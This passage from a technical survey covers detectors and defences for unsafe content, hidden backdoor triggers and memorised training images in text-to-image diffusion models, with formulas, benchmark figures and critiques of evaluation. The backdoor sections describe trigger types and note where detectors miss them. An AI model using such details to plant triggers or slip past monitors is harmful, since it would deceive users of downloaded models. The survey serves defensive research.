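The output is one feature vector per category. A small trained network converts each vector into a probability, so Wukong can report which kind of unsafe content it has found. When Liu and colleagues replaced attention with a plain average over all positions, AUROC on their own test set fell from 0.955 to 0.865. Training with a single safe-or-unsafe label instead of seven category labels gave an AUROC of 0.893.

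The full detector reached an AUROC of 0.877 on I2P and 0.936 on CoPro, a collection of machine-written unsafe prompts with harmless counterparts. On disguised prompts from three attack methods, its AUROC ranged from 0.834 to 0.918. On all three main test sets, its AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the first step and peaked within the first ten. When Liu and colleagues switched the prompt after the first step from a girl covered in blood to a dog on the grass, blood still appeared in the image. This is a single example, but it shows that content can take hold early, which helps explain why step 10 isn't too soon to judge an image.

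CSTI (Conditional Semantic Trajectory Interception) is the detector with which Li and colleagues compared steps and layers. It starts from the difference between one layer's activations with and without the prompt:

$$D_t = H_t^{\text{prompt}} - H_t^{\text{empty}}$$

$D_t$ is a large array, with many channels at every position in the picture. CSTI reduces each channel to two numbers, its mean over all positions and its root mean square (the square root of the average squared value). If the prompt raises a channel by 1 in half of the picture and lowers it by 1 in the other half, the mean is 0 but the root mean square is 1. If the prompt raises it by 1 everywhere, both are 1. At a 5% false-positive rate, the detector caught 86% of unsafe prompts using only the means, 83% using only the root mean squares, and 94.5% using both.

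CSTI collects these numbers at steps 5, 10 and 15. A layer with 1,280 channels would give 2 × 3 × 1,280 = 7,680 of them, far too many for the 400 examples Li and colleagues used to train each detector. They therefore applied principal component analysis, which replaces the numbers with the 128 combinations that vary most across the training examples. Logistic regression then assigns each combination a weight and adds up the results:

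$$s = w^{\top}v + b$$

Here $v$ is the list of 128 values, and a higher score $s$ means greater risk. The 400 examples are 144 prompts for the concept, such as nudity, and 256 harmless ones, none of them attack prompts. Each generator and each concept needs its own detector.

Across the five generators, CSTI caught 92% to 96% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false-positive rate. Its weakest result was 78%, on one collection of disguised prompts. Logistic regression did better on average than three more flexible classifiers, including a small neural network. This may be partly because the training set was so small, which makes a flexible classifier more likely to learn coincidental patterns.

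### Turning scores into a decision

The simplest rule is a fixed cut-off. Wukong stops a run if any of its seven probabilities is above 0.5 at step 10. Liu and colleagues varied the cut-off between 0.4 and 0.7 and found that the F1 score on their own data stayed above 0.88. FlowGuard can check several steps and stops the run if any score reaches 0.5.

A cut-off of 0.5 is arbitrary unless the scores happen to be well spaced around it. Yang and colleagues tested a version of IGD with three layers instead of five. Its AUROC was 0.965, slightly better than the standard version's, but its accuracy was 50.15%. Although it ranked the prompts very well, nearly all the scores must have fallen on the same side of the cut-off. A different cut-off would probably have made it far more accurate.

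Latent Variable Defense combines the outputs of many steps. It counts how many of the first $\eta$ steps come out as unsafe and stops the run if the count is at least $\lambda\eta$. With $\eta = 20$ and $\lambda = 0.6$, that means 12 of the first 20. For videos from MagicTime, Pang and colleagues report the following:

| Steps checked | Unsafe outputs needed | True-positive rate | False-positive rate |
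|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 95% | 32% |
| 3 | 2 | 95% | 33% |
| 3 | 3 | 91% | 10% |
| 20 | 12 | 99% | 2% |
| 20 | 20 | 81% | 0% |

Judging a video from a single step catches most unsafe videos but also stops a third of the harmless ones. Requiring an "unsafe" result at all 20 steps removes the false alarms, but a single mistaken "harmless" result lets an unsafe video through. The 12-of-20 rule works better than either. It was less accurate on AnimateDiff and VideoCrafter, with true-positive rates of 95% and 94% and false-positive rates of 12% and 13%. Pang and colleagues chose the best settings using the same few hundred test videos on which they reported performance, so all of these figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

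They also propose a shortcut for ending a run before all the checks are complete. As written, it stops the run once the number of unsafe outputs so far reaches $\lambda$ times the number of steps so far. A single unsafe output at the first step meets that condition, so the shortcut would stop every run that the one-step detector stops, including 32% of harmless videos, and lose the benefit of counting. A safer version would wait for 12 unsafe outputs. It would make the same decisions as the full rule and could still end a run as early as step 12.

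None of these rules tells an operator in advance how many harmless requests the monitor will stop. CSTI's does, under one assumption. After training a detector, Li and colleagues run 200 additional harmless prompts through the generator and store their scores, $s_1$ to $s_{200}$. A new request with score $s$ then receives the value

$$p_{\text{safe}}(s) = \frac{1 + (\text{number of stored scores} \ge s)}{200 + 1}$$

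CSTI stops the run if $p_{\text{safe}}$ is at most a chosen level $\alpha$, which Li and colleagues set at 0.075. With 200 stored scores from harmless requests, this means it stops a run when at most 14 of them equal or exceed the new score. If 14 do, $p_{\text{safe}}$ is 15/201, or 0.0746, but if 15 do, it is 16/201, or 0.0796, and the run continues. Despite its name, $p_{\text{safe}}$ is a rank, not the probability that the request is safe.

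This limits false alarms because a harmless request is unlikely to have one of the highest scores. When its score is ranked with the 200 stored ones, it is equally likely to land in any of the 201 places, provided nothing sets the request apart from the others. The system stops it only if it lands in the top 15, which happens at most 15 times in 201, or about 7.5% of the time. This calculation assumes exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the 200 calibration prompts and the new harmless request leaves their joint probabilities unchanged. The assumption holds if all the prompts are drawn independently from a single source, but not if the calibration prompts are everyday captions and the new request comes from a horror-film studio.

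Even when the assumption holds, the bound limits only the average false-positive rate across all harmless requests and all the sets of 200 prompts that might have been drawn. A violence detector could meet it while stopping half of all requests for chefs with knives, if such requests were rare. The set drawn may also be unrepresentative. The long-run false-positive rate for one set would usually lie between about 4% and 11%, according to the standard theory of ranked samples. A larger calibration set would narrow that range.

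The measured rates raise some doubt about exchangeability in Li and colleagues' data. The version that used only step 5 had a false-positive rate of 15.9%, averaged over detectors for several generators and concepts. Chance alone would not normally put that average so far above 7.5%. More likely, the calibration prompts and the test prompts differed in some way that affected the step-5 scores. The same could happen to the three-step version when real users' requests differ from the calibration prompts.

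The bound also applies to each detector separately, so a service that runs one detector for nudity and another for violence, each with a bound of 7.5%, could stop up to 15% of harmless requests. The bound limits only false alarms. A detector that assigned random scores would satisfy it but catch only about 7.5% of unsafe requests.

### What does each detector learn to predict?

Suppose a user types a violent phrase, but the random noise the model starts from happens to lead to a harmless picture of a kitchen. Whether the monitor should stop that run depends on what it is meant to prevent. It learns which runs to stop from its training labels, which describe either the prompt or the picture.

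| Detector | A training example is unsafe if ... | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Variable Defense | the finished video is unsafe | Paid participants, or the researchers |
| IGD | the prompt comes from I2P | Nobody checks the image |
| Wukong | the image from this prompt and random start is unsafe | GPT-4o-mini, with a moderation model as a second opinion |
| FlowGuard | the finished image is unsafe | Qwen3-VL-32B |
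| CSTI | the prompt represents the forbidden concept | The choice of prompts |

*InGuard* fine-tunes its detector on latents from generation runs and compares it with filters for finished images, so the detector is also meant to judge the picture.

IGD's labels are the least clear. Yang and colleagues define an unsafe example as one whose generated image contains unsafe content, but they label every I2P prompt as unsafe and every COCO caption as safe. Labelling by prompt and labelling by image can give very different results. When Liu and colleagues generated ten images for each I2P prompt, their automatic labeller judged only 32% of the images unsafe, although 83% of the prompts produced at least one unsafe image.

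IGD flagged about 90% of the I2P prompts in its main test. If 32% of the I2P runs would have produced unsafe images, then at least 57 of every 100 were stopped even though they would have produced harmless ones, and the published accuracy includes these as successes. The real number may differ because Liu and colleagues' main generator was SDXL and IGD's was Stable Diffusion 1.5.

Using COCO for the harmless half creates another problem. A classifier could separate I2P's gallery prompts from COCO's photo captions quite well by learning to tell dramatic digital paintings from snapshots, without learning anything about nudity or violence. This suggests that IGD does so to some degree, but testing that would require harmless prompts from the same gallery, which Yang and colleagues did not include.

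Two of their results fit the inference, though neither is conclusive. When the classifier sorted prompts into eight groups, it correctly identified 94% of the COCO captions but no more than 67% of the prompts in any unsafe category. However, I2P's categories overlap, which makes them hard to tell apart. Accuracy was 91% at step 5, fell to 81% at step 15 and returned to 90% only at the end, whereas a detector of picture content should improve as the picture forms. But predicted noise may be a less useful signal in the middle of a run.

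IGD was right 90% of the time on 500 toxic prompts from the web forum 4chan. An earlier research team had selected these prompts partly because their sentence structure resembled that of COCO captions, so this result is the best evidence that IGD doesn't depend entirely on how I2P prompts are written. But the prompts are blunt enough that Detoxify, a text filter that did little better than guessing on I2P, scored 99.7% on them. IGD's 93% on a second outside collection is weaker evidence because those prompts come from Lexica, the same gallery as I2P.

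FlowGuard's training data make this shortcut less useful. Its harmless examples include prompts in the same ornate gallery style as its unsafe ones. One published safe prompt, for instance, describes an elf girl beside a magic fountain and ends with a string of rendering terms. The labels also depend on the finished image, so the same prompt can be labelled safe on one generator and unsafe on another. However, the training labels are biased towards "unsafe", because Yang and colleagues told the labelling model to call an image unsafe if there was any reasonable doubt. People labelled the test images. A classifier trained on the model's labels would tend to flag borderline pictures that a person would pass, which may explain some of FlowGuard's false alarms.

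Wukong's labels come closest to describing what a particular run will show. Liu and colleagues generated ten images from each of 7,640 prompts, labelled all 76,400 images individually, and manually checked about a tenth of them. Labels for the same prompt often differ between random starts. One suggestive prompt about fingers on bare skin produced an innocuous close-up of hands from one start and an image labelled sexual from another.

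A good score on these labels doesn't prove that Wukong can tell two such runs apart. Liu and colleagues drew one random start per prompt in the evaluation, so a detector could do well by learning which prompts usually turn out badly. They also added COCO prompts, which are easy to recognise as harmless, to the test data. Wukong's AUROC of 0.955 was far above the best text filter's 0.783, but the text filters had not been trained on Wukong's labels. A fairer comparison would train a text classifier on the same labels. An even better test would score each detector only on pairs of runs that share a prompt but differ in outcome, which Liu and colleagues' dataset makes possible.

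Li and colleagues compared CSTI with IGD and Wukong on Stable Diffusion 1.4, scoring them against labels for the prompts rather than the pictures. At a 5% false-positive rate, CSTI caught 95% of unsafe prompts, IGD 91% and Wukong 84%. This scoring favours detectors that learned from prompts. If Wukong correctly predicts that an I2P prompt labelled unsafe will produce a harmless picture, Li and colleagues count that as a miss.

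Even so, Wukong flagged 87% of the I2P nudity prompts and 77% of the violence prompts in that comparison, while only about a third of I2P images were unsafe in Liu and colleagues' own data. Li and colleagues may have chosen more explicit prompts, and a threshold set on ordinary harmless prompts can be quite low. Either could raise the rates, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that Wukong's score also reflects what the user asked for, even though its labels describe only the images.

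## Can internal signals expose hidden triggers and copied training images?

The detectors described so far look for content such as nudity or gore, but two other failures, backdoors and memorisation, can produce images with no such content. A backdoor is a rule that an attacker hides in a model's weights. It makes the model produce an output the attacker chose when the prompt contains a secret trigger, but the model otherwise behaves normally. Memorisation is a model's tendency to reproduce a training image, exactly or nearly, in response to an ordinary prompt.

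A filter for unsafe content can easily miss both hidden triggers and copied training images. Suppose someone types "a chef slicing a ripe tomato" with a Cyrillic "o" that looks just like the Latin one, and a backdoored model responds with a picture of a cat. The prompt and the picture are both harmless. A nudity detector would flag the output only if the attacker had chosen a nude image. A copied photograph can be just as innocuous. Midjourney, a commercial image generator, banned prompts containing "Afghan" to avoid recreating a famous copyrighted portrait of an Afghan girl. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Detecting, Explaining, and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models* that the ban doesn't stop the model from recreating it. An operator could compare every finished picture with the training images, but would need access to all of them.

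A hidden trigger or a memorised training image overrides the prompt's normal effect on the picture. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of both in the model's attention maps and in the difference between its predictions with and without the prompt.

### When every word has the same map

Backdoors mainly threaten people who download models from public websites. These users want to find the trigger, so they have no reason to delete a monitor from the generation loop.

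*T2IShield* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early detector of hidden triggers in text-to-image models. Normally, each word's attention map roughly outlines its own part of the picture. When the prompt contains a trigger, the other words' maps come to resemble the trigger's map, which Wang and colleagues call the "Assimilation Phenomenon". They argue that this happens because the trigger has to suppress the other words to force its own picture.

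T2IShield averages each word's map over all 50 steps and applies one of two statistical tests. The simpler test measures how far the maps lie from their common mean:

$$F = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \lVert M^{(i)} - \bar{M} \rVert_F$$

Here $M^{(i)}$ is the map for word $i$, $\bar{M}$ is the mean of all $L$ maps, and the double bars denote the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of squared entries. Suppose a picture has only two regions, left and right. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 for "chef" and 0.2 and 0.8 for "tomato", $F$ is 0.42. If a trigger flattens them to 0.55 and 0.45 for "chef" and 0.45 and 0.55 for "tomato", $F$ falls to 0.07. T2IShield flags a prompt when $F$ is below 2.5, a cut-off chosen for full-sized maps.

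The other test keeps more detail by computing a covariance matrix, which records how the maps vary together. It then passes the matrix to a linear classifier trained on triggered and harmless prompts.

Wang and colleagues evaluated the simple test and the covariance test on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with two attacks, using 3,000 triggered and 3,000 harmless prompts. The triggers were not used to set up the tests. The average F1 score was 0.865 for the simple test and 0.889 for the covariance test.

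### Backdoors that leave most of the prompt alone

The explanation for assimilation suggests that detection based on it may miss triggers that change only part of a picture. A trigger that replaces the whole picture must suppress all the other words in the prompt, but one that only turns a dog into a cat can leave the sofa and the window unchanged.

Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) plotted attention maps from backdoored versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 for *BackdoorDM*, a benchmark covering nine attacks and four defences. The maps clearly became alike when the trigger called up one fixed image, but stayed distinct when it replaced a single object. They also used GPT-4o to check how much of the rest of the prompt survived in the picture. The share was 5.5% for Rickrolling, an attack that redirects the whole prompt, and 85% for EvilEdit, which alters the meaning of a short phrase.

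Lin and colleagues did not measure how often T2IShield catches triggered prompts, but they did test its repair stage. This stage finds the trigger by repeatedly splitting the prompt in half and checking which half still produces the same picture, then edits the model's weights so that the trigger loses its effect. In the original experiments, the better of two editing methods cut the attack success rate from 97% to 1% and left pictures that closely resembled normal ones. In Lin and colleagues' tests on five object-replacement attacks, the repair cut attack success to zero, but accuracy on harmless prompts also fell to zero, from between 71% and 84%. They don't explain this, and such uniform zeros may come from a fault in their implementation, so the repair should be tested again before it is judged on this result.

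### Following the end-of-text token

To detect the subtler attacks, the team behind T2IShield built a detector that tracks how attention changes during generation, described in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The text encoder adds a special token to the end of every prompt, whose embedding summarises the whole text. The team observed that this token's attention map normally changes faster than the other tokens' maps early in the run. The team suggests that the model starts from the summary and then shifts its attention to individual words. This shift is slower when the prompt contains a trigger.

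The simpler version of their detector measures how much each map changes between consecutive steps and compares the end token with the average of the rest:

$$\text{score} = \sum_{j}\Big(\Delta_{\text{end}}^{j} - \tfrac{1}{L-1}\sum_{i \neq \text{end}} \Delta_i^{j}\Big), \qquad \Delta_i^{j} = \lVert M_i^{j+1} - M_i^{j} \rVert_F$$

Each step adds to the score the change in the end token's map minus the average change in the other tokens' maps, and a low total indicates a backdoor. For example, if the other maps change by 0.008 on average, a change of 0.010 in the end token's map adds 0.002 to the score, while a change of 0.006 subtracts 0.002.

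The second version also takes account of how the maps influence one another. It treats each token as a node in a network, with stronger links between tokens whose maps are more alike, and gives the nodes states $X$ that evolve according to

$$\dot{X} = FX + cA^tX$$

The matrix $A^t$ contains the links at step $t$, and $c$ sets their strength. $F$ (unrelated to the score above) makes each state decay, and the end token's state decays ten times as fast as the others. The detector solves this equation numerically and applies the same comparison to the states instead of the maps.

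Wang and colleagues assembled 6,500 prompts with triggers and 6,500 matching prompts without them, covering five attacks. For each attack, they set up the detectors using prompts from four backdoors and tested them on prompts from two others with different triggers. The table compares T2IShield's simple test with the second version of the new detector.

| Attack | Trigger | What the attacker alters | T2IShield: AUROC / F1 | Dynamic Attention Analysis: AUROC / F1 |
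|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | A lookalike letter | Text encoder | 1.00 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| Villan Diffusion | A word | A small set of add-on weights | 0.89 / 0.80 | 0.99 / 0.97 |
| EvilEdit | A short phrase | Cross-attention matrices | 0.57 / 0.08 | 0.80 / 0.75 |
| IBA | An unusual word order | Text encoder | 0.94 / 0.01 | 0.98 / 0.67 |
| BadT2I | An invisible character | The model's weights, by fine-tuning | 0.60 / 0.22 | 0.61 / 0.60 |

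The average AUROC rose from 0.80 to 0.88. The average F1 score rose from 0.42 to 0.79, but that comparison is misleading. When half the prompts are triggered, flagging every prompt gives an F1 score of 0.67. The new detector only matches that score on IBA and falls below it on BadT2I, at 0.60. The comparison also favours the new detector because Wang and colleagues chose its threshold using other triggers from the same five attacks, while T2IShield kept its old cut-off of 2.5. On IBA, T2IShield ranked the prompts well, with an AUROC of 0.94, but hardly any triggered prompts fell below the cut-off.

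The new detector still has advantages. On EvilEdit, which barely disturbs the other words, its AUROC was 0.80, while T2IShield's was close to chance. It also finishes within about six steps, or 0.4 seconds on the test hardware, while T2IShield needs the full run, about 3 seconds. The new detector remained effective against Rickrolling on two related models. Wang and colleagues also tested an attack designed to evade the detector, which lowered its AUROC slightly.

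The attacks that preserve most of the prompt are the hardest to detect. In Lin and colleagues' object-replacement test, BadT2I kept 82% of the rest of the prompt's content and EvilEdit kept 85%. In the same test, both attacks were less reliable than Rickrolling. GPT-4o found the attacker's object in 40% of BadT2I's images and 61% of EvilEdit's, compared with 97% of Rickrolling's.

### How hard does the prompt push?

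Memorisation involves no attacker and often no odd word to find. The clue is that a memorised prompt leads to the same picture from almost any random starting noise, whereas an ordinary prompt for a chef gives a different chef in a different kitchen each time. The memorised prompt has to push the denoising process hard enough to overcome the starting noise.

Wen and colleagues measure this push using the two predictions that classifier-free guidance already makes at every step:

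$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \lVert \epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}} \rVert_2$$

The double bars denote the length of the difference vector, and $T$ is the number of steps included. For example, a difference of 3 in one value and 4 in another has length 5. A large $d$ suggests memorisation.

The test of this signal used 500 prompts that the researcher Ryan Webster had previously found to reproduce training images in Stable Diffusion 1, and 2,000 other prompts from image captions, a prompt gallery and random strings. Using only the first step of generating a single image, the detector had an AUROC of 0.960 and caught 76% of memorised prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. With ten steps it caught 94.4%. An alternative method, which makes many images from one prompt and checks whether they match, caught 52% with 16 finished images and took about 40 seconds, compared with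 2 seconds for the ten-step test.

Partial copies tend to give a weaker signal (a smaller $d$) than exact copies, so a high threshold would miss them first. Webster's list includes partial copies called "template" cases, in which the composition matches a training image but colours or styles vary. *You Don't Need All That Attention* (2026), which proposes a way to suppress memorisation, evaluates verbatim and template copies separately.

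If memorised prompts are rare, most flagged requests can be false alarms even at a 1% false-positive rate, but the operator does not have to refuse them. Wen and colleagues propose adjusting the prompt's embedding until $d$ falls and then generating the picture, so a user whose prompt was wrongly flagged would still get a picture, but one that follows the prompt less closely.

### Attention entropy

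Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, looked for the cause of the strong push in the attention maps. They measured how widely attention spreads over the prompt's tokens using entropy:

$$E = -\sum_i a_i \ln a_i$$

Here $a_i$ is the average attention on token $i$, and the weights sum to 1. If four tokens have weights 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, the entropy is 0.095 + 0.150 + 0.105 + 0.078 = 0.43 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Four equal weights of 0.25 give 1.39 nats, the maximum for four tokens.

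In the late steps, attention is normally concentrated, and a memorised prompt makes it more spread out. The text encoder adds a token at the beginning of every prompt, and because the encoder processes text from left to right, this token carries no information about the words that follow. Late in an ordinary run, over 80% of the attention rests on it, because the composition is settled and the model needs little more from the text. With a memorised prompt, much of the attention stays on a few particular words or on the end and padding tokens, which leaves less for the beginning token and raises the entropy.

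The direction reverses in the earliest steps, when memorised prompts have lower attention entropy than ordinary ones. At that stage, the model spreads its attention over many words of an ordinary prompt while it works out the scene, but already relies on a few tokens of a memorised one. The same entropy value can therefore be normal at one step and suspicious at another.

Ren and colleagues built two detectors from these observations. The first averages entropy over the last fifth of the run and adds a term for how attention to the end and padding tokens has changed since the first step. The second uses only the entropy in the fourth cross-attention layer at the first step. They compared both with Wen and colleagues' signal on two versions of Stable Diffusion, generating one image per prompt. Each cell gives the AUROC and the share of memorised prompts caught at a 3% false-positive rate.

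| Signal | Steps used | Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Stable Diffusion 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the push | First | 0.966 / 84% | 0.922 / 58% |
| Size of the push | All 50 | 0.996 / 99% | 0.983 / 96% |
| Entropy, all layers | Last fifth | 1.000 / 99.7% | 0.978 / 88% |
| Entropy, fourth layer | First | 0.993 / 98% | 0.997 / 98% |

The fourth-layer detector is the most useful of these for stopping a run early. Ren and colleagues chose the layer using Stable Diffusion 1.4, so the detector's result on version 2.0 is more convincing. However, ChatGPT generated all their ordinary prompts, and its consistent writing style may be easier to distinguish from Webster's prompts than real users' requests would be.

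Two experiments also showed that the model relies on the attention patterns in these maps. Removing the 60% of tokens with the least attention hardly changed memorised pictures, while ordinary pictures changed after far fewer tokens were removed. In the other experiment, blocking the end and padding tokens and increasing attention to the beginning token reduced the average similarity between the generated pictures and the training images from 0.7 to between 0.25 and 0.3.

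### Later tests of the memorisation signals

Research from 2025 and 2026 supports the basic observations but adds caveats about how to use them. *The Devil is in the Prompts* (2025) applied Wen and colleagues' signal to a model that generates synthetic chest X-rays. A near-copy of a training image could expose a patient's scan, a harm that filters for nudity or violence would not detect. The paper links memorisation to the traces that de-identification leaves in the text accompanying the scans.

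Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, argue that the size of the push is informative mainly at high and medium noise. Their proof assumes that the probability of nearby images falls off about equally in every direction, which generally stops being true when little noise remains. At low noise, they found that the direction of the push is informative because it aligns closely with the model's unprompted prediction for memorised images. They combined size and direction in one score that needs no denoising steps. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2, it outperformed earlier detectors that also need none. In practice, including the late steps seems to make the size of the push only slightly less informative. Wen and colleagues' detector caught 94.4% of memorised prompts after ten steps and 93.4% at the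 end of the run.

The choice of sampler affects some signals. *Broken Memories* (2026) compared detectors on Stable Diffusion 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1 with two samplers, using ordinary prompts from a gallery, photo captions and GPT-4. The PNDM sampler improved the paper's own signal but did not help attention entropy, which the paper describes as relatively independent of the path the sampler takes. This makes attention entropy convenient for a service that changes samplers to save time.

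*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads* (2026) traces memorisation to a small number of attention heads in the shallow layers, where attention maps with and without the prompt differ most. Its detector sums scores from selected heads in layers 0 and 3, and its results on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0 are competitive with earlier methods. Layer 3, counting from zero, appears to be the same fourth layer that Ren and colleagues picked using a different measure. This agreement makes it less likely that the layer's usefulness was a coincidence. The small number of heads involved also suggests why averaging over all layers and heads can weaken a signal at the first step.

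Wen and colleagues, Ren and colleagues and *Broken Memories* all tested versions of Stable Diffusion with prompts that Webster had already identified, so much of this evidence comes from the same source. The results show how well the signals recognise known copies, but a model may also have memorised images that nobody has found yet, and these perhaps show less obvious signs.

### What counts as a normal attention map?

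An attention map is evidence of a backdoor or a copied training image only when compared with the maps the same model produces on ordinary prompts. If those ordinary maps change, the detector can fail even though the signal it relies on is still present.

T2IShield's simple test had a precision of 92.5% on Rickrolling and 66.1% on Villan Diffusion, using a cut-off of 2.5 for both and catching similar shares of triggered prompts. If half the prompts in each attack's test set were harmless, as in the full set, the test wrongly flagged about 8% of harmless prompts for Rickrolling and 49% for Villan Diffusion. The second rate is probably higher because installing the Villan Diffusion backdoor also changed the attention maps for prompts without a trigger.

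Timing can have the same effect. When Wang and colleagues moved the window for the network version of Dynamic Attention Analysis from steps 1–6 to steps 3–8, its F1 score on the training data fell from 0.83 to almost zero. With a new threshold, it could have scored 0.67 even with no signal, by flagging every prompt. Most likely the old threshold no longer suited the detector's outputs. The simpler version was far less sensitive to the change, scoring 0.81 with the later window.

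Someone who downloads a suspicious model has no clean copy to compare it with. They could run a few hundred of their own ordinary prompts through it and set the threshold from those scores, much as CSTI does with its 200 harmless prompts. Few if any of these prompts would contain the secret trigger, unless the attacker had chosen a common word. This would limit false alarms on that model and might have made T2IShield effective against IBA, where it ranked prompts well and only the threshold was wrong. It would not help with BadT2I, because at an AUROC of about 0.6 the scores of triggered and harmless prompts overlap too much for any threshold to separate them.

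## How can attention be used to change only the unsafe part of a picture?

An attention map shows which words influence which parts of a picture, so a defence can use it to decide where to act. Early constraints did not use attention maps and pushed the whole picture away from a forbidden concept, which weakened the concept but also changed harmless parts. Newer methods try to confine the change to one region, to certain links between tokens, or to a few attention heads.

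### Pushing the whole picture

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), which Schramowski and colleagues introduced in 2022, extends classifier-free guidance. To the usual noise predictions with and without the prompt, SLD adds a third, for a written description of unwanted content, and subtracts its influence:

$$\tilde{\epsilon} = \epsilon_{\text{empty}} + s\Big[(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}}) - S\,M\,(\epsilon_{\text{unsafe}} - \epsilon_{\text{empty}})\Big]$$

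Here $s$ is the usual guidance scale and $S$ is the strength of the safety guidance. $M$ is 1 for every value in the latent where the prompted prediction exceeds the unsafe prediction by less than a set threshold, and 0 elsewhere. Suppose the empty, prompted and unsafe predictions for one value are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, and $s$ is 7.5. Ordinary guidance gives 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.3 = 2.45. With $S$ and $M$ both at 1, SLD gives 0.2 + 7.5 × (0.3 − 0.4) = −0.55.

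$M$ compares two predictions value by value, and the unsafe prediction describes an entire picture, so $M$ does not show where the unsafe content is. If the description mentions blood, that prediction may also imply dim light and a different pose, and the subtraction affects those as well. In the chef example, it could make the tomato paler and the kitchen brighter.

SLD reduces this damage by waiting for the composition to settle before it intervenes, which takes 15, 10 and 7 steps in its weak, medium and strong settings. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the resulting trade-off on Stable Diffusion 1.4 in *Detect-and-Guide*. They generated four images for each of 931 sexual prompts from I2P and counted exposed body parts with NudeNet, an automatic nudity detector. They also generated images for 1,000 harmless COCO captions and used FID to measure how far each defence had moved them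 from the undefended model's images.

| Defence | Exposed body parts detected | Drift on harmless captions (FID) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,070 | 0 |
| SLD, weak | 856 | 23 |
| SLD, medium | 660 | 32 |
| SLD, strong | 207 | 41 |
| Detect-and-Guide | 86 | 24 |

Stronger settings of SLD removed more nudity but also changed harmless pictures more. Detect-and-Guide, the new method, removed more nudity than any SLD setting and changed harmless pictures about as much as the weakest setting did.

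### Finding the region first

Detect-and-Guide keeps the subtraction but uses an attention map to decide where to apply it and how strongly. The simplest version would use the map for the words "nude person". In a test, that map also covered parts of the background and highlighted a cat, possibly because the model associates "nude" with anything that wears no clothes.

One method adjusts a phrase's embeddings and leaves the generator's weights unchanged. It uses eight generated images, five with nudity and three without, in several styles and with some cats and dogs. Grounded-SAM, an automatic tool that outlines whatever a text label names, marked the exposed skin in the unsafe images and left out hair and faces. The safe images had empty outlines. An optimiser then changed the embeddings step by step until their attention maps matched the outlines.

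The cross-attention layers already compute queries from the image features during generation. Detect-and-Guide compares these queries with keys made from the adjusted embeddings, which gives every position a score between 0 and 1. It applies guidance only where the score is at least 0.01. If those positions cover 80% or more of the picture, as can happen early on before any object has formed, it applies no guidance.

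The strength at each position is the product of two factors. The first is five times the share of the picture that the unsafe object fills, measured as the share of positions with a score of at least 0.5. The second rises from 1 to 5 with the position's score. The strength can reach 5 × 0.2 × 5 = 5 for an object that fills a fifth of the picture, but can't exceed 0.5 for one that fills 2%.

Li and colleagues tested the map's own contribution by adding it to SLD's strong setting. SLD alone reduced detections by 81% with a drift of 41, while SLD with the map reduced them by 98% with a drift of 28. Detect-and-Guide also relies on adjusting the guidance strength to the score, not only on the mask. Its standard version, which uses a different form of guidance, reduced detections by 92%, but by only 54% when the strength no longer depended on the score.

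Some weight edits removed more nudity than Detect-and-Guide but made pictures match harmless captions less well. No nudity was detected with SalUn, one of these edits, but a vision-language model rated its caption match at only 0.42, compared with 0.72 for Detect-and-Guide and 0.70 for the undefended model.

Li and colleagues found that the method fails mainly when nudity is established within the first few steps, before guidance can have much effect. They attribute these cases to memorised training images. That fits the earlier finding that memorised prompts have an unusually strong effect on generation from the first step.

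*SafeCtrl* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2025) also locates a region, but it changes what the prompt's words contribute there instead of subtracting a concept from the predicted noise. It adds small trainable modules to a frozen Stable Diffusion 2.1 model. A detection module compares the image features with learned tokens that represent unsafe concepts. It then combines the resulting map with a self-attention map, which spreads each score to closely related positions, filling gaps in the outline. To keep the mask steady, SafeCtrl blends 70% of the current map with 30% of the previous step's mask.

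A separate module computes an alternative cross-attention output $Z'$ from the same prompt, using its own key and value matrices. SafeCtrl mixes this with the ordinary output $Z$ according to the mask $\bar{M}$:

$$Z_{\text{new}} = (1-\bar{M})\,Z + \bar{M}\,Z'$$

Where the mask is 0.9, the layer's new output is 90% alternative and 10% ordinary, and where it is 0, the layer's output is unchanged. Zhang and colleagues trained the alternative matrices on pairs of safe and unsafe images with direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one example in each pair over the other. They did not specify what should replace the unsafe content, so the model fills the region with something that suits the scene. In their published examples, a gun became a toy and a ghost became a snowman.

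On I2P, SafeCtrl reduced NudeNet detections from 586 to 55, compared with 212 for SLD's medium setting. These counts can't be compared with those for Detect-and-Guide, because the generators and test procedures differ. Zhang and colleagues also tested a version that applied the alternative output to the whole picture. It left slightly fewer detections, 48, but its FID on the I2P images was worse, at 20.7 compared with 12.1 for the full version. Because only the mask differed, this is the most direct evidence here that a local change preserves the rest of the picture with little loss of safety.

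A change inside the mask can spread through self-attention in later layers and steps, so Zhang and colleagues' claim that safe areas remain "entirely untouched" is too strong. Comparing the pixels outside the mask with and without SafeCtrl would show how far the change spreads.

Detect-and-Guide begins at step 5 of 50, while SafeCtrl acts mainly in the later steps, because Zhang and colleagues found that its outlines became accurate only in roughly the last fifth of the run. They measured this on ordinary objects, such as cars and horses, for which labelled outlines exist. A rough location may be enough for guidance, but blending two outputs requires a more precise outline. By the later steps, the pose and composition are settled, so the model can change little beyond clothing, texture and small objects.

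### Limiting what reaches an unsafe patch

SafeCtrl's blending would not work on FLUX.1 without changes, because FLUX.1 has no separate cross-attention output. Yang and colleagues found that unsafe meaning enters FLUX.1 during the first three steps. Their defence, the Unified Visual Safety Regulator (UVR), restricts what can flow into an unsafe image patch.

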